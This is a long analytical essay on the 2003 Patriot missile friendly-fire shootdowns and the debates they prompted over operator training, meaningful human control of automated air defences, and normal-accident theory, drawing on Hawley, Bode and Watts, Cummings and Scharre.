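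According to the 2006 report, the remedy would take years of practice. Hawley and colleagues cited one estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, and another estimate of 10,000 hours. The practice also has to include a coach who explains why a decision was good or bad. From what they had observed, much of the practice in air defence units was closer to free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision, and many Army courses moved everyone along at the same pace and ended on a fixed date.

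They also warned that adding the errors of 2003 to the simulator would not solve the problem, because future battles would bring different anomalies. They pointed to the US Navy, which spent more than ten years on research after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy concluded that crews needed practice in adapting their decisions to ambiguous situations, and that it had to train teams as well as individuals. Patriot operators, they wrote, would need to find a path between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

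Hawley and Mares (2007) continued the series with *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. In Hawley's summary, the training reports argued that as a system becomes more complex, its operators need both more training and a different kind of training.

### The same errors in a later test

An operational test soon gave the Army a chance to see whether it had learned from Iraq. The test covered Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a new software package that the Army had written to correct many of the deficiencies that had surfaced there, and Hawley's team joined to evaluate human performance. The test also included a new fire coordination centre in the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. If the centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from the usual control stations. With this plan, the branch implicitly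 accepted that two people in a van could no longer handle an engagement alone.

The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006, and Hawley thought the training went badly. The unit completed its scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". Tracks dropped out, the system matched tracks wrongly, and units lost their network connections. Many of the human errors resembled those of 2003.

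Hawley gave no figures, so readers can't tell what "all-too-frequent" meant. He also wrote in the same report that when testers don't know how competent the crews are, they can't separate the equipment's faults from the crews', and by his own account the PDB-6 crews were poorly trained. The test is therefore good evidence that machine and crew together could still make these mistakes three years after the war, but weaker evidence about the cause. A more sceptical operator also can't fix dropped tracks or lost connections.

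The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the current training standard did not adequately prepare operators for PDB-6. Its evaluators could insist on a plan to fix faulty equipment, but they had no authority to require a plan from the commands responsible for training. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems, and Hawley said his team came under enormous pressure to support it on the promise of later fixes.

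Before the test ended, its emerging results led the officer who managed Patriot requirements to ask how more than 20 years of human factors work on the system had missed such problems. Hawley reviewed the files of MANPRINT, the Army programme meant to fit systems to the people who use them. He found that its assessments had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, even as the operator's job changed. When human errors appeared in tests, people usually dismissed them as isolated training issues to deal with later, and mostly never did. He also blamed his own profession: "we as a community missed the elephants in the middle of the room."

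### Growing doubts about supervision

In 2017 Hawley returned to the subject in his essay for CNAS, writing in a personal capacity. He said he was less optimistic about automated weapons than he had once been.

The essay describes the history behind the first step of the 2007 model. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot was only a little more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it. Its automatic mode was a much bigger change, because the Safeguard logic it used was meant for a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Yet its automatic mode remained mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement already under way. On this account, the designers neglected the crew's job and also borrowed logic from a weapon that had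 needed very little from its crew.

Hawley's early studies had supported the case against using automatic mode on conventional aircraft. He thought the 1991 war led the Army to abandon that caution. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and the Army was pleased with its performance. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

His best-known conclusion is that an automated system run by inadequately trained people is "a de facto fully automated system". The military had long required positive human control over such weapons, but in his experience people claimed to have met the requirement when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. If he is right, the official distinction between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one depends partly on the crew's ability, which nobody can judge from the weapon's design.

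He then wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work. People are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at keeping the broad awareness they need to intervene well. He called reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". The 2006 report had already described the task as nearly impossible, but better design and training were expected to make the risk manageable. By 2017 he was questioning whether training could ever be enough, which weakens his second recommendation.

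Even so, Hawley did not want to ban such weapons or do without automatic modes. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who insist on making each decision could be overwhelmed. A crew that trusts the machine too little may then fail as badly as one that trusts it too much. Caution also created a danger after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask, so Hawley thought that this put the Patriot out of action and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more of them.

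He set three conditions for using such systems prudently:

- Users accept that the system is fallible, and build up trust through experience of when it deserves trust and when it needs checking.
- Operators develop real expertise by practising on hard cases, and the Army does not treat a completed drill as proof of skill.
- Developers test the system with expert users early enough to change the design. In the usual military process, most of the serious evaluation comes when the design is nearly finished.

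The Army had partly met the first two conditions. It had accepted that the Patriot is not always right, added oversight to firing decisions, and begun teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened training substantially, operators still moved on before they became proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still appeared when tests departed from the script. The third would require changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons, which Hawley considered more daunting. He did not claim that meeting all three would prevent every accident.

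### What Hawley had foreseen

In the essay, Hawley also says that in 1992, while working on a command and control project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, he wrote an unpublished paper warning about automation. He says his arguments for caution had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. By Hawley's account, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

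Nobody can check this directly from the public record. Hawley's endnote for the 1992 paper cites the 2005 primer, which has the same title but discusses the Iraq war and does not mention an earlier draft. Of the primer's 40 references, 27 date from 1992 or before, which makes an early draft plausible but does not show what it predicted.

A research note from the same period is a better test. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) reported on work done between October 1992 and September 1993, while he worked for a contractor. He was helping to develop a simulator for studying how people supervise automated air defences, but the project ended early for lack of money.

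Several of its warnings hold up well. Hawley wrote that operators who no longer control a system directly lose their awareness of the situation and, over time, their skills. When something abnormal happens, they may be slow to notice and take too long to decide. He observed that the military trained people for automated systems much as it had for manual ones. He criticised even the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which operators made keyboard entries and pressed switches in response to the machine's decisions. He argued that this gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role, but that positive control required more than "perfunctory participation".

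Hawley also warned in the note that operators can easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. This warning resembles his later account of the tactical director's mistake in the F/A-18 case, but he took the point from another researcher and applied it to future systems with many adjustable levels of automation.

Unlike the later account, the note does not discuss fratricide, the misclassification of aircraft as missiles, or crews who trust the machine too much, and it does not advise against the Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley suggested in the note that expert software might let relatively unskilled operators perform satisfactorily with much less training, provided that more skilled people at higher levels made the complex decisions. That is hard to reconcile with his later insistence that the crews themselves need expertise.

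The note was a research agenda, not a warning to commanders, so the 1992 paper may well have covered what the note leaves out. The public record supports a narrower claim than the warrant officer's. Almost nine years before the shootdowns, Hawley had described in print how automation could leave operators unprepared to intervene, but not the particular mistake that killed three airmen.

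## The argument that the crews had control only in name

By 2017 Hawley doubted that training could make people reliable supervisors of the Patriot, but he still wanted the Army to keep its automatic modes. Several scholars and campaigners draw a harsher conclusion from the same deaths. They argue that someone whose only power is to stop a fast machine doesn't meaningfully control it, and that governments shouldn't cite the person at the console as proof of human control. Their proposed remedies range from better screens to an international treaty.

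### Singer and the unused veto

P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution responded to experts and officers who promised that there would always be a human in the loop. In his book *Wired for War* (2009) and in *In the Loop?* (2009), an essay drawn from it, he argued that people had started to leave the loop long before anyone armed a robot. American bombers in the Second World War already carried a bombsight that calculated when to release the bombs.

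Singer's main example was the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system displayed the airliner with an icon that made it look like an Iranian fighter. The plane was broadcasting a civilian signal, but Singer wrote that none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew was willing to challenge the computer. He gave the Patriot shootdowns only a few sentences and treated them as much the same event. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as Iraqi rockets, and the crews, with a few seconds to decide, accepted its judgement. In both cases, he concluded, the people in the loop had "only veto power" and were unwilling to use even that.

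This conclusion combines two claims that call for different remedies. Crews who had only a veto needed more authority or more time, while crews who had a usable veto but would not use it needed better reasons to doubt the machine. The Vincennes doesn't fit the first claim. By Singer's own account, Aegis was in its semi-automatic mode, so the crew had to authorise the launch, and doing nothing would have saved the airliner. His example is better evidence that requiring a crew's approval can give them as little real control as a veto does.

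Singer, who proposed no rule, warned that armed forces would keep making sensible exceptions, such as letting a robot fight on after it loses its radio link, and that each exception would move people further from the decision to fire.

### Responsibility and blame

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, wrote about the Patriot cases in a 2004 paper on automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophy article, cites her paper for the three deaths and adds that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. If that is right, the crews did not simply trust the machine. Riggs similarly told CBS News that operators wondered whether the targets on their screens were real. But an operator can know that some tracks are false and still have no way to tell in time whether a particular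 one is. The operators' doubts therefore support the argument that they had control only in name better than they support the view that the crews trusted the system too much.

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the interface of a system that can harm people may create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and their own actions. She thought accountability would suffer more when users saw the interface as a legitimate authority, and she wanted designers to take this into account. The idea fits the Patriot crews, who saw a missile symbol and never knowingly decided to kill an airman. But she presented the buffer only as a possibility, and the published findings on the 2003 shootdowns do not cover how responsible the crews felt.

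Elish (2019) looked at how people assign blame after an accident. She calls operators a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Hawley's objection to reprimanding the tactical director is similar. If a veto is too weak to count as control, it doesn't justify putting all the blame on the person who held it.

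The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, because a person must judge whether each use is lawful and right. This argument rests on principle and doesn't depend on accidents. For someone who holds this view, the Patriot cases are a warning that a state might comply only on paper, by keeping a person in the chain who has no real chance to make that judgment.

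### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" for the missing quality in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. By May 2014 the term was a major theme of the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015). The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

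Article 36 left the term "meaningful human control" open so that states could negotiate its meaning, but it set a minimum. A machine must not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is going on, is not in control. Stricter definitions require people to deliberate about the target before every attack.

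Much of modern air defence would struggle to meet the stricter standard, yet campaigners mostly concentrated on future weapons. Human Rights Watch was an early exception. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), it argued for banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It also raised concerns about existing systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, because they gave people only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. It saw these systems as forerunners of fully autonomous weapons and called for more research on them.

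The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, was less worried in 2020. It wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) challenges that assumption. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international politics, published the report with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. They share the coalition's aim of a treaty, so their disagreement with it is over which existing weapons would pass the test. The Patriot's record gives them good reason to raise the question, since the system was used in Iraq to destroy missiles but destroyed two crewed aircraft.

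### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts call human control over air defences meaningless in two senses. First, they argue, operators cannot deliberate because the system is too fast, its tasks are too complex and it demands too much of its crew. Second, they say, control has become less meaningful over the years as successive upgrades have shifted more of the work to the machine. An accident can illustrate the lack of deliberation, but a claim about decades of change needs wider evidence.

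To grade control, they adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| What people do | How Bode and Watts class it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop |
| Choose from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop |
| Approve an attack on a target that a program has selected | On the loop |
| Have a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | On the loop |
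| Take no part, while a program selects and attacks the target | Out of the loop |

Bode and Watts argue that approval can turn into a veto in practice, because when the system works at machine speed, an operator has time only to go along with it or object. This lets them extend the argument beyond automatic mode. They call the Patriot's semi-automatic mode "in the loop", but on their own scale, approving a target that the computer has picked is only "on the loop". The inconsistency matters for the Tornado shootdown because the published British findings do not give the battery's firing mode.

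Watts and Bode (2021) compiled evidence of the trend in a separate document, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, which describes 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Of these, 11 are short-range guns and missiles, 11 defend a wider area, and six are built to stop ballistic missiles. Each entry covers the system's history, users, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Two figures serve as rough measures of automation: the time the system can take in automatic mode between detecting a target and engaging it, and the number of targets it can track or engage at once.

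The French Crotale needs about six seconds to react and can track eight targets. The Dutch Goalkeeper needs five or six seconds and can track 30, and the Russian S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten and can engage 36 at once. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could meaningfully deliberate, and if necessary abort an attack, in about six seconds.

Probably nobody could exercise real control in the response times the catalogue lists, but those figures measure how quickly the machines can respond, not how long crews have had in combat. The catalogue lists no response time for the Patriot, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

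The evidence has other limits, most of which Watts and Bode acknowledge. They relied on public material, including manufacturers' marketing, and could not be sure of the systems' exact capabilities or the rules under which crews use them. At least one entry goes further than its source. Watts and Bode write that a Crotale operator has only a time-restricted veto, but the passage they quote is about overriding the computer's choice of sensor, not stopping a shot.

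The claim about change over time is even harder to support, because the entries don't measure what operators understood or could influence before and after an upgrade. Many upgrades added automation, but some helped the operator. A new thermal camera lets a Crotale crew see whether a target is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, and a new Goalkeeper console reportedly lets its operator track and engage fast boats by hand.

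### The Patriot among five failures

Bode and Watts studied five shootdowns to find out what operators do. They chose these cases because investigators and reporters had revealed more about the people involved than is usual for air defences. Two were the Patriot cases, and the other three involved airliners: the one that the Vincennes shot down, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

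Singer described a Vincennes crew that trusted the computer too much, but Bode and Watts describe one that misread it. The Pentagon's investigation concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. The Aegis display showed the airliner climbing, while the crew told the captain that the plane was descending. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had gone to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A nearby American frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain did not fire. Bode and Watts conclude that the complexity of working with such a machine can lead people either to trust it too much or to misread it.

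The Patriot is Bode and Watts's most detailed case, and their account of it relies heavily on Hawley's work. They list six of the British board's eight factors, leaving out the rules of engagement and the coordination of airspace, and concentrate on the relationship between operator and machine. Their argument rests on the mismatch between the operator's job and the means to do it, which Hawley had also stressed. To step in well when the system fails, an operator needs to know how the computer classifies tracks, where it tends to go wrong and what else is in the sky. Bode and Watts argue that the 2003 crews lacked both this knowledge and time, so they could not overrule the machine even though they formally had the power to do so.

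They add that a state can satisfy a legal requirement for human control with very little actual control. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal force. The law does not define the phrase, and Hawley thought it had barely affected how the military develops and operates air defences.

The case study is good evidence that a formal veto can be useless. It gives weaker support to another of their conclusions, that control at the console matters more than limits on where and when a state uses a weapon. A working IFF set on the Tornado, or a battery site further from the flight path, might have prevented that shootdown however little the crew understood about the software.

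### A standard set by practice

Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim is that air defences have already lowered the standard of control that states accept. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour, and states can share one without writing it down. In their account, states give operators a job that experts know is nearly impossible. After an accident, officials blame human error or make tactical changes, then keep adding automation. States thereby come to treat the reduced human role as acceptable. Diplomats may then write "meaningful human control" into a treaty after their own armed forces have come to count very little control as meaningful.

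They illustrate the danger by quoting Lord Astor, who told the House of Lords in 2014, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations, even with the Phalanx. If authorising a weapon can mean having a few seconds to object, Parliament could learn very little from his statement even if it was true.

The claim's weakness is that Bode and Watts infer a norm from conduct that has another explanation. States may automate because missiles are fast, yet dislike how automation affects their crews. After the shootdowns, the American military tightened control by requiring Air Force permission to engage, a rule Bode and Watts mention. The Defense Science Board's task force also wanted operators to be more involved.

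However, permission from a distant headquarters doesn't help a crew understand what its screen shows, and Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened training much. The evidence fits a military that tolerates weak supervision at least as well as one that approves of it. Tolerating it can still set a precedent for other countries. But a practice that its users dislike should be easier to change than one they approve of, so the Patriot may be a less discouraging example than Bode and Watts suggest.

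### What a treaty would demand

Bode and Watts want states to write three conditions into international law, in addition to the power to abort an attack:

- Operators understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- They understand enough of the situation around them.
- They can scrutinise the machine's choice and do not over-trust it.

Meeting these conditions means, among other things, giving operators information from outside the system to compare with its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such information, so the proposal addresses a real failure in this respect.

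The argument is harder to apply to ballistic missiles, which Hawley thought too fast for people to take a direct part in each engagement. Bode and Watts call their conditions hard boundaries but do not say which of the 28 systems would meet them. A strict reading of the conditions could rule out automatic mode even for a city under missile attack, while a loose reading would let a state declare that its crews understood the system and change nothing. Bode and Watts also argue that a treaty would help the military by making the operator's job doable, but that would be true only if governments gave up some speed or paid for better-informed crews.

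American military officers have continued to argue for the same standard, but they emphasize other concerns and examples. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the Defense Department to adopt meaningful human control and begins with the rapid progress of large language models and other general-purpose AI. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) draws on the history of submarine warfare, landmines and drone strikes.

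### Whether a veto can be made to work

A defender of supervised weapons can reply to all these writers that the strength of a veto depends on the system's design, the time available and the crew's training. The night of 2 April offers some support for this. In Riggs's account, Alpha Battery's officers had the same kind of weapon and saw the same wrong symbol as the battery that killed Lieutenant White, but they had time to check the flight data and held their fire. The RAF board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which also suggests that time can make a veto effective.

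Design can also help. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy's research led to changes in the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, presents the Patriot as an example of how organisations can institutionalise automation bias, and contrasts the Army's approach to automation with the Navy's. If the organisation accounts for part of the problem, weak supervision is partly a choice that an armed force can reverse.

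Safeguards can also fail. Commanders introduced a standby rule after the Tornado's loss, but by Hawley's account a single order undid it less than two weeks later. Bode and Watts accept that rigorous training is necessary but deny that it solves the problem, because even good crews have limited awareness when they monitor a complex machine. The reply is therefore effective against the claim that supervision is always meaningless, which Bode and Watts mostly avoid by writing about "specific targeting decisions". It is much weaker when a crew has only a few seconds and no information except the machine's own symbol.

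In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Cummings later argued for "meaningful human certification" of the weapon instead of meaningful human control, a concept she called "illusory". She agreed that operators who face time pressure, too much information and life-and-death choices are very far from having such control. But she also cited, among other examples, a 1994 friendly-fire case in which American F-15 pilots who were fully in control of their weapons mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. She thought autonomous weapons might in theory decide faster and more accurately, and noted that a similar argument had led to automated defences such as the Patriot.

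Cummings agrees with Bode and Watts that hurried operators do not really control such weapons, but she would rely less on the operator's role, while they want to restore it. Certification still has support in American military writing, where Deveraux (2026) makes it one of the pillars of a framework for employing lethal autonomous weapons.

The Patriot's history also poses a problem for this proposal. By Hawley's account, the Army already had test results that pointed to misclassified tracks, and it relied on operators to catch the errors. Certification would have protected the airmen only if someone had the authority to keep the Patriot out of automatic mode or away from friendly aircraft until the Army fixed the fault.

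## The argument that complex weapons will have accidents

Certifying a weapon protects people only if testers find its dangerous faults before it is used in combat. Several think tank writers doubt that anyone can find them all. They argue that the Patriot is so complicated and fast that an accident was likely eventually, even with competent people in charge. They therefore pay as much attention to how far a failure spreads as to how often failures happen.

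Paul Scharre has made this argument at greatest length. He served in an Army sniper team in Afghanistan and later, as a Pentagon civilian, led the group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons. He then ran a project on autonomous weapons at CNAS. He made his case in the report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) and retold both shootdowns for general readers in *Army of None* (2018).

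Hawley gave Scharre comments on the 2016 report, and Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 essay, which helped bring the Army's research into the policy debate. Their accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown are therefore not independent. For one disputed step, Scharre relied on his correspondence with Hawley.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Scharre relies on a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that some systems are prone to accidents because they combine two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next so quickly people have no time to improvise. A large bureaucracy is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually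 catch a mistake before it does much harm.

At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the warning light. A second valve then opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, and its light failed. As Scharre recounts, all this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

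Each fault was minor and preventable. Perrow saw the essence of the accident as "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". He called such accidents normal because he thought they followed from the nature of the system, not because they were frequent. Better engineering makes them rarer, but nobody can list every possible interaction, so nobody can rule out such accidents or calculate their rate with much confidence. Perrow concluded that society must live with the risk of the most dangerous systems, shut them down or redesign them radically.

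The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) addressed the subject in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). In an interview with Scharre, UNIDIR researcher John Borrie asked why autonomous weapons should be any different from nuclear plants and airliners.

### The F/A-18 as a normal accident

Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 case well, at least in Scharre's 2018 version of events:

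1. The batteries supporting the advance on Baghdad stood in a line along the main highway, not spread over an area as usual. Two of their radars probably interfered with each other, and this produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
2. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles but had left ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Only the standby setting on the launchers held back a shot at a ballistic missile.
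3. The crew saw the false track, and a commander ordered the launchers out of standby.
4. Two PAC-3 missiles launched at once.
5. The missiles flew to where the radar had told them to look and found no ballistic missile there. Their own seekers locked on to Lieutenant White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby.

The first and last steps are complex interactions. By this account, the trouble came from where the batteries stood, and no radar had broken down. White's aircraft was sending its IFF signal, and Scharre writes that the Patriot's radar showed it as an aircraft. Neither protected him, because the system was shooting at something else. The third and fourth steps show tight coupling, because there was no pause after the order for an officer to notice a misunderstanding.

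The second step may be the most instructive. To prevent a repeat of the first accident, commanders had put two safeguards on shots at the kind of target the Tornado had resembled, but only one on shots at ballistic missiles. Scharre notes that they had no evidence at the time of a similar confusion between aircraft and ballistic missiles. The accident that followed was different from the one they had guarded against.

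The explanation is less certain than the book suggests. In 2016 Scharre called the last step only a possibility and wrote that Army investigators still didn't know why the missiles had hit the F/A-18. If the track was White's own aircraft, as Riggs reported, the first and last steps didn't happen and the case is a simpler one of misclassification. The launch can also be explained without a mysterious interaction, since anyone who knew the system well could have predicted what the launcher order would do. One realistic rehearsal of the new standby rule might have revealed the danger.

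### The Tornado and faults people already knew about

Scharre tells the story of the Tornado from the perspective of the officer who decided to fire, a 22-year-old second lieutenant. Her unit was using older equipment than it had trained on, and the night before it had shot down what it took to be its first Iraqi missile. When the Tornado appeared, she asked other Patriot units by radio whether they saw an anti-radiation missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to see one.

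The same battery later made four of the war's nine successful missile engagements, which makes the case harder to judge. Its crew was quick to fire at what the screen showed and killed two airmen, but it also did more than its share of the missile defense the Army had sent it to provide. Any rule that slowed the crew down would also have weakened its defense against missiles.

In 2016 Scharre described the shootdown as the failure of three "separate, independent systems": the computer's identification, the IFF and the human operator. He thought the crew could have coped with the failure of any one or two. But the RAF board's findings suggest that the three were connected, because a single fault in the aircraft weakened all of them. The computer treated the missing IFF reply as one reason to classify the aircraft as a missile, and the crew had little information besides that classification.

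Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre uses the term for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, in which an earthquake cut the plant's main power and caused the tsunami that flooded its backup generators. Hidden connections like these support Perrow's view of complex systems better than three separate pieces of bad luck would.

In other ways the Tornado shootdown is a poor example of a normal accident. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the board thought a short delay would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown, so the coupling was looser than in the second case. The faults were also already known. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the weaknesses of IFF were familiar. Scharre concludes that a Patriot community more alert to near misses and known problems could have prevented this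 shootdown. Elsewhere in the book he writes that both shootdowns were inevitable according to Perrow's theory. The two statements are compatible only if some accident was inevitable but this one was not.

### Why testing may not be enough

Scharre also expects accidents because even a small chance of error leads to many errors if it is repeated often enough. Suppose tests showed that a weapon had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it encountered one. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible Patriot observations of friendly aircraft in 2003 in the millions. With that many encounters, a weapon that officials might reasonably call safe would have shot down hundreds of friendly aircraft.

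The same arithmetic makes the real Patriot look much safer than the imaginary weapon. If there were two million encounters, two losses mean a failure rate of one in a million. To be 95% confident before deployment that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about three million independent trials without a failure. A computer simulation can run that many, but it includes only conditions that somebody thought of. If testers had simulated only batteries spread over an area, they would not have seen what happened when the Army lined them up along a road.

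### How far a failure spreads

If some failures cannot be prevented, the harm each one does matters. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its destructive power, rate of fire, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people take to step in.

He illustrates the idea with weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and searches a small area, so an operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target. If both misidentify friendly radars in the same way, the Harpy is more likely to come across one. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles would be worse, because it could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.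 The same faulty software could do far less harm in a drone that needed a person's approval before each shot.

Scharre compares the person to a circuit breaker. People make mistakes, but he thinks thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas a software fault affects every copy of a weapon. If the Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the same display, as Hawley found, then training had made their mistakes more alike, which weakens the contrast in this case.

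He applies the idea to 2003 by arguing that human operators quickly regained control and kept the individual accidents from growing into "mass fratricide". He thinks the error that destroyed the Tornado might well have happened again without them. His later book gives little support to this argument. In it, the Patriot crew finish their shift believing they have had another successful day, and people work out the truth only after the Tornado goes missing. Nobody at a console stopped a Patriot partway through a series of errors. Commanders changed the settings afterwards, but even that did not save White. Riggs reports that Alpha Battery checked its target's flight data and held fire, which is a better example of a human circuit breaker.

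Scharre also acknowledges that adding a person doesn't always help. In 2016 he wrote that a person and a computer together could beat either alone at chess, but not in very fast games, where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. In those games, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He compares this to defence against many missiles at once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about as much time to decide as these chess players.

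CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that the scenarios people usually fear, such as runaway weapons, pose little real risk of friendly fire or civilian casualties, because armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process for delivering force. But a larger process also has more connections that can fail. An earlier report, CNA (2017), warned that the US military's persistent trouble making its systems work together already raised the risk of friendly fire, and that autonomous systems could make this problem worse.

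### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers in a rival school study organisations that run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. They call these high-reliability organisations and attribute their success to highly trained people, constant attention to what might go wrong, and a habit of learning from near misses.

Scharre's best example is the American submarine fleet. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme in which staff check every critical part against its specification when they install it and again at each inspection or repair. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost only one submarine since the programme began, in 1968, and that the programme had not certified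 it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories by studying the safety of American nuclear weapons. He had expected high-reliability theory to explain why none had gone off by accident, but he found a long series of close calls and reluctantly decided that the evidence favoured Perrow.

Accident records alone can hardly settle the dispute. Perrow's theory predicts an accident at some unspecified time, so a clean record doesn't refute it. High-reliability researchers promise very few accidents, so a single accident doesn't refute them either. A more practical question for the Patriot is whether a better organisation would have caught the faults that mattered. It probably would have caught those in the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, it might have missed the false track, but it might still have trained people to know what the launcher order would do.

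Scharre thinks the submarine fleet's methods would work less well for autonomous weapons in war. Reliable organisations learn from daily experience, but war is rare and peacetime training can't reproduce it. These organisations also don't usually face an enemy looking for weaknesses to exploit. They depend on people who notice trouble and adapt, and a fully autonomous weapon would operate with nobody there to do that.

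### Patriot and Aegis

Scharre used Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, as his example of a weapon that people had learned to run reliably. He visited the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where Captain Pete Galluch had sailors demonstrate the system on a simulator.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | A handful of modes | Four levels of automation, which crews can combine and vary by threat |
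| Who writes the firing rules | Designers, years earlier | The ship's officers and senior sailors, before each deployment |
| Who decides | In the Tornado case, a new second lieutenant | The captain, or an officer with the captain's written authority |
| Last barrier to a launch | Launchers on standby | A key that cuts power to the weapons |

Scharre's main conclusion is that Aegis carries out the captain's intentions, while the Patriot carried out those of its designers and testers, which its operators might not fully understand. When Aegis crews arrive in a new area, they test their rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything there would set off a launch. Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Persian Gulf with all the automatic firing rules switched off.

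In the demonstration, the sailors needed less than a minute to fire by hand. They then switched Aegis to the setting in which it fires on its own, with the key still in the safe position. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered them to turn the key, and Aegis fired within seconds. A sailor immediately turned the key back.

This is almost the sequence that killed Lieutenant White. But the sailors knew that removing the last barrier would fire the missiles, while in Hawley's account the Patriot's tactical director did not. The similarity is good evidence for Scharre's view that people's understanding of the automation matters more than the number of safety catches.

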